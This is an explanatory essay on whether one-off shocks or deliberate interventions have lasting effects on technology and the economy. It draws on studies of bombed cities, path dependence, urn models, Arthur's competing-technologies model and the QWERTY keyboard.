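# Can a single intervention change the long-run course of technology?

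## What does it mean to change the long-run course of technology?

Economists, historians and philosophers have long disagreed about how far a single event can alter the later course of technology and the economy. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein found that most of the Japanese cities devastated by American bombers in 1945 regained their rank by size within about fifteen years. Railway track width, however, has kept the mark of an early choice. The economic historian Puffert recounts that in the 1820s the English engineer George Stephenson adopted the width used for horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, and over half of the world's railway routes still use it. The question is which of these cases a deliberate act resembles, and whether its influence could outlast a change as large as the industrial revolution.

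A shock is a one-off event, such as a bombing campaign, that changes an economic or technological quantity and then stops acting. An intervention is a deliberate, bounded act meant to change a path, such as setting a technical standard or funding a research programme. Stephenson's choice of track gauge falls somewhere between the two, since he kept to the width he knew and wasn't trying to shape the railways of later centuries. Shocks are easier to study. Bombers rarely pick a city for its growth prospects, whereas governments tend to fund technologies that already look promising and might have prospered without the money. Much of the best-measured evidence therefore concerns shocks, and applying it to interventions takes some care.

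### What an event can change

Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of Japan's population, which is a relative measure. Shares can recover even if everyone stays poorer. If the war had cut every city's population by a tenth, no city's share would have changed.

A level effect moves a quantity up or down once, while a growth effect changes how fast it grows from then on. Suppose an economy grows by 2 per cent a year. An improvement that permanently leaves output 5 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been is a level effect. Raising the growth rate to 2.1 per cent is a growth effect. The higher growth rate takes about fifty years to produce the same 5 per cent gain, but after two hundred years the gain is 22 per cent.

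An event can also change the direction of technology, meaning which technologies people develop. If all railways ran on a wider track, locomotives, wagons and tunnels would be different, but the world's income might be much the same, so statistics on output might not show the change.

### Compared with what?

Each of these effects is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the event. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, and comparing before and after the event does not reveal the effect.

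Suppose a research programme produces a new engine in 1900 that other engineers would otherwise have produced in 1910, a counterfactual lag of ten years. If something better replaces the engine in 2100 either way, people use it for two hundred years, ten of them because of the programme. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, define contingency as the extra time for which some feature of the world exists because of an event, divided by the total time for which it exists given the event. The engine's contingency is 10/200, or 5 per cent. If nobody else would have built the engine, its contingency would be 100 per cent. Multiplying contingency by the total duration, and by the average value per year of the extra time, gives the value that the event added.

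The ratio works best when the event only adds time, as MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. An early engine may also bring later inventions forward, and if the entire chain of successors arrives ten years sooner, the programme has done more than the 5 per cent figure suggests. But such a lead is hard to keep. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord explains that when only some fields advance, the others will probably hold them back, as when an engine needs steel that won't be available for another ten years.

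Ord distinguishes moving all progress forward by a year from advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, which he calls differential progress. The effect of a change in timing can end without anyone undoing it, because people would eventually have made the same inventions anyway. A change in direction lasts until someone takes up the neglected technology, which could happen within a decade or take much longer.

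### Ord's four kinds of lasting change

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents these distinctions with a curve, v(t), which gives the value of humanity at each moment t from the present until humanity's end at time τ. One's theory of value determines what the height represents; for a classical utilitarian, it is the happiness at that moment minus the suffering. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. A simple, permanent change can shift or stretch the curve, either sideways or upwards, which gives four pure cases.

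| Change | New curve | Meaning | Value added if the end date stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | v(t + δ) | Everything arrives δ years sooner | about (final value − present value) × δ |
| Speed-up | v(γt), with γ above 1 | History runs γ times as fast | about (final value − average value) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ |
| Gain | v(t) + g | Every moment is better by the same amount g | g × τ |
| Enhancement | k × v(t), with k above 1 | Every moment is better by the same proportion | (k − 1) × average value × τ |

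In the last column, "value" before the multiplication signs means value per year. An advancement moves the curve to the left, which skips δ years at the present level, adds δ years at the final level, and makes everything in between happen earlier. Surprisingly, even an advancement that never fades is therefore worth no more in a future of a billion years than in one of a million, unless the longer future also reaches a higher level. An advancement can even do harm if progress itself brings the end, say through a weapon that destroys humanity soon after its discovery, because the end then comes earlier too and nothing replaces the years skipped.

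Ord's curve measures value, which a new technology may raise or lower, but the same shapes can also describe technological capacity. For capacity, a speed-up resembles a growth effect, while gains and enhancements are level effects. The categories overlap when growth is exponential. In the economy growing at 2 per cent, a permanent 5 per cent level effect is the same as a permanent lead of about two and a half years, and Ord notes that on an exponential curve an advancement acts like an enhancement. A change of direction fits none of Ord's four categories, because it can give the curve a new shape.

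A change belongs in one of the three stronger categories only if it would not have happened anyway. If a speed-up was bound to happen at some point, whoever caused it only brought it forward, so it counts as an advancement. Ord thinks this is probably true of farming, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Scholars agree less about the industrial revolution. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so it may have been a real speed-up. Similarly, a scientific discovery that someone else would have made later is a temporary improvement rather than a gain, whereas saving something irreplaceable from destruction can be a gain. Most research programmes would probably count as temporary advancements.

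Ord multiplies the effect of a temporary change by a decay curve that starts at 1 and falls. The curve may reach zero on some date, approach zero without reaching it, or level off above zero. Which shape is right is an empirical question that economists have a standard way of approaching.

### How to measure fading

Let x(t) be the difference between the actual world and the counterfactual, t years after the event. The simplest assumption is that the same fraction of the difference, ρ (the Greek letter rho), survives each year:

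x(t+1) = ρ · x(t)

After t years the remaining share of the original effect is ρ multiplied by itself t times. The half-life is the time in which half of the effect disappears, and setting that remaining share to one half gives

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(ρ)

*An Unbiased Appraisal of Purchasing Power Parity* (Cashin and McDermott, 2003) uses this formula to estimate how quickly price-adjusted exchange rates return to normal after a disturbance. Davis and Weinstein apply the same formula to the logarithm of a city's population share.

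| ρ per year | Half-life | Left after 50 years | Left after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 years | 0.5% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 years | 60% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 693 years | 95% | 82% |
| 1 | infinite | 100% | 100% |
| 1.01 | none: the effect doubles in 70 years | 164% | 732% |

When ρ equals 1, the effect stays the same size permanently, and later events add to it. When ρ exceeds 1, the effect compounds, as when a technology with a small lead attracts more users because it leads. This growth must eventually stop because no technology can hold more than the whole market, so a value above 1 describes an early phase of takeover.

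When ρ is close to 1, very small differences in it determine whether an effect fades and how quickly, but this is also where estimates are worst. Researchers have to infer ρ from data that contain new disturbances every year, and the usual statistical method, least squares, tends to underestimate it. Cashin and McDermott cite simulations with 40 observations and a true value of exactly 1, in which the estimate is about 0.13 too low on average. An estimate of 0.87 implies a half-life of five periods for an effect that never fades. In their own data, the usual method gives Australia's exchange rate a half-life of 63 months, and one of their corrections makes it infinite. A second correction, which also allows for disturbances that carry over from one month to the next, gives an average half-life of about eight years across twenty countries, compared with the customary three to five. A third,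 which also allows for changing volatility, lowers the average to about five. A short record that seems to show an effect fading is therefore weak evidence that the effect will vanish.

Davis and Weinstein have an advantage here, because they know which disturbance they are looking at and how much destruction it caused. But they concede that an effect may have a part that fades and a small part that stays. Suppose nine-tenths of an effect fades with ρ = 0.9 and the remaining tenth is permanent. After fifty years about 10.5 per cent of the effect is left, nearly all of it permanent. Someone who studied only the first twenty years would correctly report a strong recovery from most of the effect, but would miss the permanent part, which is the only part that matters over centuries.

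Some effects stay at full strength until an event, such as the repeal of a law or the replacement of a whole industry, nullifies them. The equation still describes the average size of such effects. An effect with a 1 per cent risk of nullification each year has a 60 per cent chance of surviving for fifty years, so its expected size follows the line for ρ = 0.99.

### Persistence, path dependence and lock-in

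Persistence is how slowly the difference made by a shock or an intervention shrinks. Allen and Donaldson (2022), in *Persistence and path dependence*, use the word for the long decay of a temporary change. They reserve path dependence for temporary changes that have permanent effects because they send the economy towards a different resting point. MacAskill and colleagues use persistence more loosely, to mean the whole time a feature lasts, so the engine of 1900 is highly persistent even though the programme behind it mattered for only ten years.

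Allen and Donaldson's distinction also shows where the fading equation stops applying. With a constant ρ, a large push and a small one fade at the same rate. In a path-dependent process, a small push may fade while a larger one may carry the system past a threshold from which it does not return. Puffert describes such processes as ones whose outcomes depend on the path of earlier outcomes as well as on current conditions. Two common causes are increasing returns, where each adoption of an option makes it more attractive to the next adopter, and switching costs, which are the money, effort or coordination needed to leave one technology for another.

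Lock-in has the least settled meaning of these terms. In general, it means that the range of likely outcomes narrows sharply and stays narrow. The economists Paul David and Brian Arthur, who developed the theory of path dependence in the 1980s, use it for a market that has settled on one technology and will stay with it because no remedy is available, even if a rival would have been better. Their critics Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis define it differently and deny that the result is wasteful in any useful sense. They argue that if fixing an outcome would cost more than the fix is worth, that outcome is already the best available.

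Writers on the long-term future have much larger changes in mind. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards. Human extinction is one of their examples. They consider time scales of millions of years or more, and worry most that powerful actors will permanently adopt a narrow set of values.

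In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows. He still finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state nobody can escape, which leaves out rulers who could change course at any time but never choose to. He concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no clear boundary. He would rather ask whether an effect could easily have failed to occur, whether it will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and whether it predictably changes how good the far future will be.

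Railway gauge clearly meets the economists' definition of lock-in. It isn't the kind of lock-in that concerns Finnveden and his co-authors, because a civilisation a million years from now may have no railways. Lock-in in either sense doesn't show that a particular act changed the outcome. A market can lock in a technology that would have won anyway, in which case the person who launched it at most changed when it was adopted.

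### Transformative transitions

A transformative transition is a technological change with consequences as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ord treats both revolutions as very large speed-ups compared with what came before. The candidate that writers on the long-term future discuss most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can.

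Transitions of this size are a problem for any forecast based on the fading equation, because ρ may change during them. An intervention with ρ = 0.99 still has about 60 per cent of its effect after fifty years. If a transition then replaces most of the systems that carried the effect and removes nine-tenths of what was left, 6 per cent remains. If the transition instead locks existing arrangements in place, the effect stays at 60 per cent. The fifty years of data from before the transition would be the same in both cases.

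## Do the effects of large one-off shocks fade?

### Recovery in Japanese cities

The heaviest American raids on Japan came in the last five months of the war, and the median city among the 66 targets lost about half its built-up area. Yet about four-fifths of the 303 cities that Davis and Weinstein studied suffered almost no damage, often for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Sapporo was out of range. American planners spared Niigata because they might want to use an atomic bomb on it, and the crew that bombed Nagasaki had set out for Kokura but found it under cloud. Researchers can therefore compare cities whose losses differed greatly, largely by accident.

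Davis and Weinstein related each city's growth after the war to its growth during it:

growth 1947–60 = constant + b × growth 1940–47 + other factors

The coefficient b equals ρ − 1, where ρ is now the share of the shock that survives the whole interval, rather than a single year. Suppose bombing leaves a city 20 per cent smaller relative to the others, measured in logarithms so that a loss and an equal gain cancel out. If b is −1, the city then grows by 20 per cent more than the others and recovers the whole loss. If b is −0.5, it recovers half. If b is 0, it grows no faster than the others and stays smaller permanently.

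Factors other than bombing, such as an earlier boom, also affected growth between 1940 and 1947 and could distort b. Davis and Weinstein therefore used only the part of wartime growth that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per head, a technique called instrumental variables. These two measures account for about 41 per cent of the variation in wartime growth.

| Growth measured from 1947 to | Pre-war growth taken into account | Coefficient b | Share of the loss remaining | Rough 95 per cent range |
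|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | no | −1.048 | none | up to 14% |
| 1960 | yes | −0.759 | 24% | 6% to 43% |
| 1965 | yes | −1.027 | none | up to 29% |

One version of the estimate controls for pre-war growth, in case the Americans had unintentionally bombed fast-growing cities more heavily. In that version, about a quarter of the loss remained in 1960 and none by 1965. The best estimate is therefore a full recovery in under twenty years. However, the ranges, about two standard errors either side of the estimates, are wide enough that a small part of the loss could have been permanent.

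Government spending explains little of the recovery of Japan's bombed cities. The populations of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55 to 96 per cent from 1947 to 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. The four cities that received the most reconstruction money per head were small northern cities that American bombers had never targeted.

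A more serious objection is that most of the missing people had fled rather than died. Deaths averaged only about 1 per cent of the population in the 144 cities with casualties, so the recovery might mostly reflect refugees returning home. But by Davis and Weinstein's figures, the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21 per cent of Hiroshima's inhabitants and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's, so returning refugees can't explain the recovery of those two cities. Many Japanese also feared radiation and discriminated against survivors, which gave people little reason to move to either city. Both nevertheless returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer than most cities.

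Davis and Weinstein's explanation is that bombs do not change what makes a place attractive, such as a harbour, a river or a large plain. They point out that the same regions of Japan have remained the most crowded through several economic revolutions. They doubt that temporary subsidies of any realistic size could permanently change which cities are large, but they allow that subsidies might change what a city produces.

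A harbour may explain a city's size, but it rarely explains which industries the city has. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) therefore follows eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities until 1969. Japanese manufacturing output fell by nearly 90 per cent between 1941 and 1946, and the damage was uneven even within a city. Between 1938 and 1948, Nagoya's machinery industry, a main bombing target, lost more than 35 per cent of its output relative to the national industry, while the city's ceramics industry gained 21 per cent.

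Factories also depended heavily on their neighbours. By July 1945, output at bombed plants had fallen by nearly three-quarters from its peak in October 1944. It had fallen by just over half at undamaged plants in bombed cities, and by about a quarter at plants in unbombed cities. If losing suppliers and customers can permanently drive an industry out of a city, we would expect that to have happened in the bombed cities.

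In that case, the worst-hit industries should have recovered a smaller share of their losses than moderately damaged ones. Davis and Weinstein tested this by comparing models with one, two, three and four possible long-run outcomes. The one-outcome model fitted best for total manufacturing and for individual industries. For population, the two-outcome model fitted slightly better, but only because its estimates implied that harder-hit cities ended up larger, the opposite of what the theory requires.

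Their conclusion that cities typically recover even their particular industries is a little stronger than their estimates support. For total manufacturing, they estimate that 26 per cent of the loss remained in 1969, although the margin of error includes zero. For single industries the estimate is 34 per cent, and the margin excludes zero. Leaving out Hiroshima lowers that estimate to about 24 per cent, and the margin then includes zero. If the loss faded at a constant rate and 34 per cent remained after 21 years, its half-life was between thirteen and fourteen years, and little of the effect would survive a century. But the figure for 1969 would be much the same if a fifth of the loss were permanent and the rest faded faster.

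### Recovery with help, and without it

Poor farming regions might fare worse than industrial cities, since people who have lost everything may be unable to save and rebuild, which economists call a poverty trap. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, looked for one in Vietnam, where it seemed most likely. American forces dropped at least three times the weight of bombs on Indochina that they had dropped in the European and Pacific theatres of the Second World War combined, and about 70 per cent of what fell on Vietnam landed in a tenth of its 584 districts.

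The heaviest bombing took place near the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. Foreign powers chose that line in 1954 and could have chosen the 16th or 18th parallel instead. Miguel and Roland therefore used a district's distance from the border to isolate differences in bombing that had little to do with local prospects. They estimate that a district with average bombing had a poverty rate in 1999 only 0.8 percentage points higher than a district with none, against a national rate of about 41 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.9 points lower to 3.5 points higher. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but consumption per head then grew about one percentage point a year faster there until 2002.

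These figures need some caution. A corrigendum in an online archive for the study, *impact bombing vietnam*, corrects the mapped positions of districts and provinces, on which the comparison depends, and updates the estimates. The recovery also had help from the Vietnamese state, which invested more per head in heavily bombed provinces, by a margin that grew after 1980. In Miguel and Roland's model, such transfers can lift a region out of a poverty trap, so the absence of a lasting gap doesn't show that the bombed regions would have recovered without them.

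Averages for whole districts may also hide lasting damage. In *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts*, Le Thy Ha (2026) compared villages in the former South Vietnam using the security scores that guided wartime air strikes. The system rounded these scores, so a village just below a threshold received much heavier bombing in the next quarter than a nearly identical village just above it. Average exposure to bombing raised the share of people in low-skilled work in 2018 by more than ten percentage points and lowered incomes by more than half, even among people born after the war. Le Thy Ha estimates that the effect on occupations takes 1.3 to 1.6 generations to disappear.

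An income loss that large is surprising when village poverty rose by only 5.6 percentage points, and results from villages near the thresholds may not apply to those far from them. But Le Thy Ha also found no lasting effect on population or education. If that is right, a place can recover its population and schooling long before its jobs, and studies that measure recovery by population will miss the slower recovery in jobs.

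Germany offers a test of whether recovery depends on who does the rebuilding. In *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II and Its Impact on City Growth*, Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm (2004) applied Davis and Weinstein's method to cities in what became West and East Germany. The losses faded in the West, but city sizes in the East behaved as if the shock were permanent. They think the different economic systems are the most likely reason. Households and firms in the West could return to places that suited them, whereas planners in the East decided where most building went and had less reason to follow the old pattern. East Germany also lost much of its population to the West, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but it does suggest that even a city with a good location needs people who are free, or willing, to rebuild there.

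### Why the old pattern returned

People return to a ruined city if its location is good, but they may also return because they expect others to. The city would recover in either case, so recovery alone cannot show which explanation is right. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, tried to separate the two by studying areas within Hiroshima, where altitude, access to water and other natural conditions differ much less than they do between cities.

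The bomb destroyed almost every building within two kilometres of the centre. By November 1945, the areas more than three kilometres out had 42 per cent more people than before, because survivors had moved there. Takeda and Yamagishi divided the city into 174 blocks and ran a regression similar to Davis and Weinstein's. The coefficient for 1945 to 1950 was −0.712, meaning that blocks regained about 71 per cent of their lost population density, relative to the rest of the city, within five years. The bomb probably doesn't explain all of the remaining gap, because the centre's share of the population was already shrinking before the war.

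Differences in natural conditions and transport links didn't account for the recovery. Takeda and Yamagishi therefore built a model in which people look ahead when choosing where to live and work, and density makes a block more productive and more pleasant. From data for 1955 to 1975, they estimated that 10 per cent more workers per square kilometre make a block nearly 2 per cent more productive, and that a denser population improves residential life by a similar proportion. With these values, the model reproduces the return to the centre by 1950. When they remove the benefits of density but keep each block's fixed advantages, the centre stays largely empty in the model.

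The full model also has a solution in which the centre does not recover. People expect it to stay empty, so they settle elsewhere, and the expectation comes true. In the example Takeda and Yamagishi calculated, a new centre forms in Niho-machi, near the port and the factory of the carmaker now called Mazda. Hiroshima's recovery may therefore have depended on where people expected others to settle.

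The origin of such beliefs isn't obvious. Rumours spread after the bombing that nothing would grow in Hiroshima for 75 years. The bomb had destroyed or damaged more than 70,000 buildings, and although the city published a recovery plan, it could provide only 3,000 units of public housing by 1950. Few residents had owned land, and on one well-known shopping street only about 28 per cent of the stores open in 1958 had been there before the war, so returning owners cannot be the full explanation. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest that the tram network, the site of the ruined castle, surviving property rights and a popular story of rebuilding may all have drawn people's attention back to the old centre, but they do not claim to know which of these mattered.

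Their argument depends heavily on the estimated benefits of density. Their productivity figure is well above the 0.3 to 0.8 per cent that an older survey they cite gives for the same 10 per cent increase in density, though it is close to several recent estimates. If the true benefits are smaller, fixed advantages must explain more of the recovery, and the model might no longer have a solution with an empty centre. The model shows only that another outcome was possible under its assumptions, not that Hiroshima came close to it.

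The two explanations have opposite implications for someone who wants to change a pattern deliberately. If fixed advantages determine where people go, a temporary push will fail, but if expectations do, a cheap, credible announcement might succeed where an expensive subsidy that nobody believes in would not. Takeda and Yamagishi also think expectations could explain why wartime destruction usually fades while many other shocks to cities have lasting effects. After a war, people tend to assume that they will rebuild what was there before, but after other shocks they may have no such expectation.

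The effect of a shock also depends on what it destroys. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Fabian Waldinger (2016) compared two losses at German-speaking universities. The Nazi government dismissed many of their scientists, most of them because they were Jewish, and Allied bombing later destroyed many of their buildings. A department that lost 10 per cent of its scientists produced about 0.2 standard deviations less research (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between departments), and this reduction persisted in the long run. A 10 per cent loss of buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect did not persist.

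Waldinger found that losing leading scientists did particular harm because such scientists attract other good ones. A university can rebuild a laboratory from its plans, but when it loses the people who would have chosen and trained the next generation, later appointments suffer too. This is encouraging for research programmes that bring talented people together. However, Waldinger compared departments, and many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in other countries. A permanent loss to Göttingen or Berlin could have been a much smaller loss to physics or mathematics, and might not have changed the direction of either field.

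### Relative position, output and growth

Miguel and Roland acknowledge that comparing districts, like comparing Japanese cities, cannot show how much the war harmed the country as a whole. They note that income per head in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. They suggest that Vietnam might have been much richer without the war, but call the comparison speculative because the countries differ in so many other ways.

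Economic theory gives good reason to expect whole economies to recover from the physical destruction of a war. When machines and buildings are scarce, each new one adds more to output, so the economy grows faster until it returns to its former path. This holds only if the war has not changed the institutions or technology that determine that path. Miguel and Roland cite work by Organski and Kugler, who found that the economic effects of the two world wars had mostly disappeared after 15 to 20 years, in capitalist and socialist countries alike.

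Financial crises destroy few buildings or machines, yet their effects on output seem to last longer. In *Growth Dynamics* (2008), Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena studied output after financial and political crises in a large sample of rich and poor countries. They found that the large losses associated with financial crises and some kinds of political crisis were highly persistent. Growth usually resumed, but not fast enough to return output to its earlier trend.

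These estimates assume that output would otherwise have followed its pre-crisis trend, which is doubtful. Banking crises often follow years of excessive lending, and if the boom was unsustainable, that trend exaggerates the loss. A crisis may also be a symptom of a deeper problem that would have slowed the economy anyway. Bombing studies largely avoid these problems. The evidence for lasting losses of output is broader than the evidence from bombed cities, but it is less certain that the crises caused the losses.

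Growth rates are even harder to change. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Charles Jones (1995) examined theories in which a permanent change in policy, such as more investment or more research, permanently changes the growth rate. Several factors that should have raised growth under these theories increased greatly in the twentieth century, but American growth showed no comparable lasting change. Jones showed that a straight line drawn through the logarithm of American income per head from 1880 to 1929, and extended to 1987, would have missed the actual 1987 figure by only about 5 per cent, despite the Depression, a world war and an enormous expansion of government and research.

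The most natural reading is that such changes mostly have level effects and don't alter the long-run growth rate. Jones's evidence is also compatible with large influences on growth that happened to cancel out. The number of American researchers grew about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, and if discoveries were becoming harder to make, the added effort may have kept growth from falling. A flat growth rate therefore shows that no single change produced a visible and lasting acceleration, but it doesn't prove that research was unimportant.

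For most of this period, the United States was also close to the technological frontier, where growth depends on new discoveries. Countries further behind can change their growth rates much more by adopting existing technology, though they can't keep catching up indefinitely. Vietnam's economy, for example, grew by about 6 per cent a year between 1993 and 2003, after market reforms.

One event can affect each of these measures differently. Suppose a war lowers a country's output by 10 per cent and its largest port loses twice as much as other cities. Ten years later, the port has regained its old share of the population, national output is still 4 per cent below its former path, and growth is back at 2 per cent. Researchers could then correctly report a full recovery in city shares, a persistent loss of output, and normal growth.

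This limits what we can learn about technology from the bombing studies. They are mainly about relative position, and the direction of technology is more like relative position than output, since it concerns which of several options people use. But a research programme that made the world permanently richer would have a level effect, and the return of bombed cities to their old rank tells us little about whether that is possible. Anyone who expects a permanent growth effect has to explain why one programme would raise growth when the large changes in Jones's data had no visible effect on it.

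### From bombs to interventions

Davis and Weinstein regard their results as a warning to governments that hope to change a region permanently with a small subsidy. If destroying half a city's buildings makes no difference after twenty years, a few years of tax relief seem unlikely to have a lasting effect. The comparison is less compelling because a subsidy is not just a smaller shock of the same kind. A bombing campaign changes the amount of capital in a place but leaves intact most of what people use to decide how to replace it.

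In their later study, Davis and Weinstein largely concede this point. Even in Hiroshima, the land and people's claims to it remained, and about 80 per cent of the population survived. Elsewhere, most skilled workers were still alive, and the railways, water supply and power network had suffered much less than other property. The old pattern may therefore have guided reconstruction. Davis and Weinstein say that whether investment on undeveloped land can permanently change a region is "a different question", but they still consider small, temporary measures extremely unlikely to shift an existing pattern of production.

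Technical standards and research programmes differ from the loss of a building, which its owner already knows how to replace. A standard affects the things that survived the shocks. It changes which equipment fits together, what engineers learn, and which design each firm expects the others to use. A research programme changes what people know and, if Waldinger is right that leading scientists attract others, who joins a field later.

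None of this shows that interventions last. The Japanese navy expanded its arsenal at Kure before the war, and the city's population rose by 50 per cent between 1925 and 1940. After the war, demand for warships almost vanished and Kure fell back to its pre-war size. Davis and Weinstein left the city out of their sample. Kure is an imperfect example because it was also heavily bombed, but fifteen years of growth and a large trained workforce were evidently not enough to keep the new population once the navy stopped buying ships. If an intervention needs continuing support, its effects can disappear when that support ends, even if it changed skills and expectations.

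The recovery of bombed cities is also evidence of persistence, because the pattern that came back was the product of earlier choices as well as geography. If every railway line in Britain had been destroyed in 1900, engineers would almost certainly have rebuilt most of them to Stephenson's gauge. They would have had drawings, surviving wagons and a workforce suited to it, and everyone would have expected neighbouring lines to use it too. The destruction would have had little lasting effect on the gauge because Stephenson's choice was still shaping what people built. An intervention made before a pattern exists may be protected in the same way, whereas a later one has to overcome the existing pattern.

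## How can a temporary push become permanent?

### Early and late draws from an urn

The Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory, is a simple process in which early accidents have lasting effects. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each red draw makes the next red draw more likely. The share of red balls swings widely at first, then settles, because adding one ball makes little difference when the urn already holds many. Nobody can predict where the share will settle, because with this starting mix every final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely.

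Suppose someone adds an extra red ball before the first draw. In a Pólya urn, the expected future share of red always equals the present share, so the expected final share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and stays there. This corresponds to ρ = 1 in the fading equation. An extra red ball has far less effect if it is added later. If the urn already holds 51 balls of each colour, it raises the expected final share to 52/103, an increase of about half a percentage point. At that stage, someone would have to add 51 red balls to match the effect of the single early one.

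Both colours survive in a Pólya urn, but many markets end up with one technology. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) therefore compared the spread of a technology to a more general kind of urn, in which the leading colour's chance of gaining the next ball can exceed its share of the balls. The paper cited a theorem by Arthur and two co-authors that if the advantage of leading grows without limit, one colour's share approaches 100 per cent.

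Suppose each colour's chance of gaining the next ball is proportional to the square of its number of balls. A colour with 60 per cent of the balls then has a 69 per cent chance of gaining the next one. An extra red ball at the start raises red's chance of taking over the urn from 50 to about 88 per cent. An extra red ball in an urn with 51 of each colour still raises that chance to about 57 per cent. This late ball has a larger effect than it would in the Pólya urn because either colour can still take over from a tie, even after a hundred draws. But ties that late are rare. One colour is usually far ahead by then, and adding one ball of the other colour barely changes the odds.

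### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gave an economic reason why buyers would follow the leader, which an urn model doesn't provide. His model became widely known through a 1989 article, which has more than 13,000 citations according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each chooses once. Half of them, the R-type, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-type, prefer B. They arrive in random order. A technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, because experience leads to better designs. If n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, the payoffs are:

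| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a(R) + r × n(A) | b(R) + r × n(B) |
| S-type | a(S) + s × n(A) | b(S) + s × n(B) |

Here r and s are the values that R-types and S-types place on each earlier adoption. R-types naturally prefer A, so a(R) is larger than b(R), and S-types prefer B, so b(S) is larger than a(S).

At first every R-type buys A and every S-type buys B. A's lead therefore rises or falls by one with each buyer, as if decided by a coin toss. Mathematicians call this a random walk. But when A's lead exceeds (b(S) − a(S))/s, even S-types prefer A, and when B's lead exceeds (a(R) − b(R))/r, even R-types prefer B. Once either lead passes its threshold, everyone buys the same technology, and each purchase widens the gap.

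Suppose each type's natural preference is worth 19 units and each earlier adoption adds 2. A lead of ten adopters is then worth 20 units, enough to outweigh the preference. If neither technology starts ahead, each has an even chance of winning, and it takes a hundred buyers on average before one does. If a programme supplies A to five users before anyone else buys, A's chance of winning rises to 75 per cent. A would have won half the time anyway, so those five users change the outcome in about a quarter of cases, even if millions of buyers follow.

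Reversing the outcome later costs much more. When A leads by ten, a subsidy of just over 1 unit would persuade the next S-type to choose B again and reopen the competition, but at a lead of 200 it would take more than 381 units per buyer. Arthur concludes that governments trying to keep both technologies alive face an awkward choice, because a small subsidy won't revive the loser and a large one may drive out the winner.

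Without increasing returns, the same five users have no lasting effect on market shares. When r and s are zero, A stays five adopters ahead on average, but that lead is negligible in a market of millions, and both shares approach one half. When payoffs fall with adoption, as with hydroelectric dams that use up the best sites, buyers switch to whichever technology is behind, so the lead can't grow.

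Increasing returns don't always produce a single winner. Arthur notes that if the benefits of experience run out, two competing technologies may both survive. Cotton manufacturers used two kinds of spinning machine into the 1920s, partly because they had access to different grades of cotton. With standards, buyers also care about what others will choose later, so a widely held belief that one standard will win can make it win, even if the belief had little basis.

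### The QWERTY keyboard

David's main example was the typewriter. In 1867 Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a machine whose metal typebars struck the paper from below. The bars tended to jam when the typist hit keys in quick succession, and the typist couldn't see the typed text without lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years improving the machine. On David's account, he rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. In a popular version of the story, Sholes wanted to slow typists down; Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) gives an example from *Fortune*.

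QWERTY's early lead was slight. Remington's typewriter venture was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs soon removed the original reason for the layout, some of them by doing without typebars. Two successful makers, Hammond and Blickensderfer, used an "Ideal" keyboard whose ten home-row letters can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

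David explains this by the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s, which its inventors had adapted to Remington's keyboard. It created three conditions that together produced lock-in:

- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was worth little to an office without typists who knew its layout, and a typist's skill was worth little without matching machines.
- Economies of scale: every office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, and every typist who learned it gave offices more reason to buy one.
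- Investments that are hard to reverse: a trained typist couldn't cheaply learn a new layout.

Manufacturers, by contrast, could change the keys on their machines quite easily, so they adapted the machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because workers could take the new skill to another firm. Railways meet the same three conditions, as the encyclopaedia entry *Path Dependence* explains.

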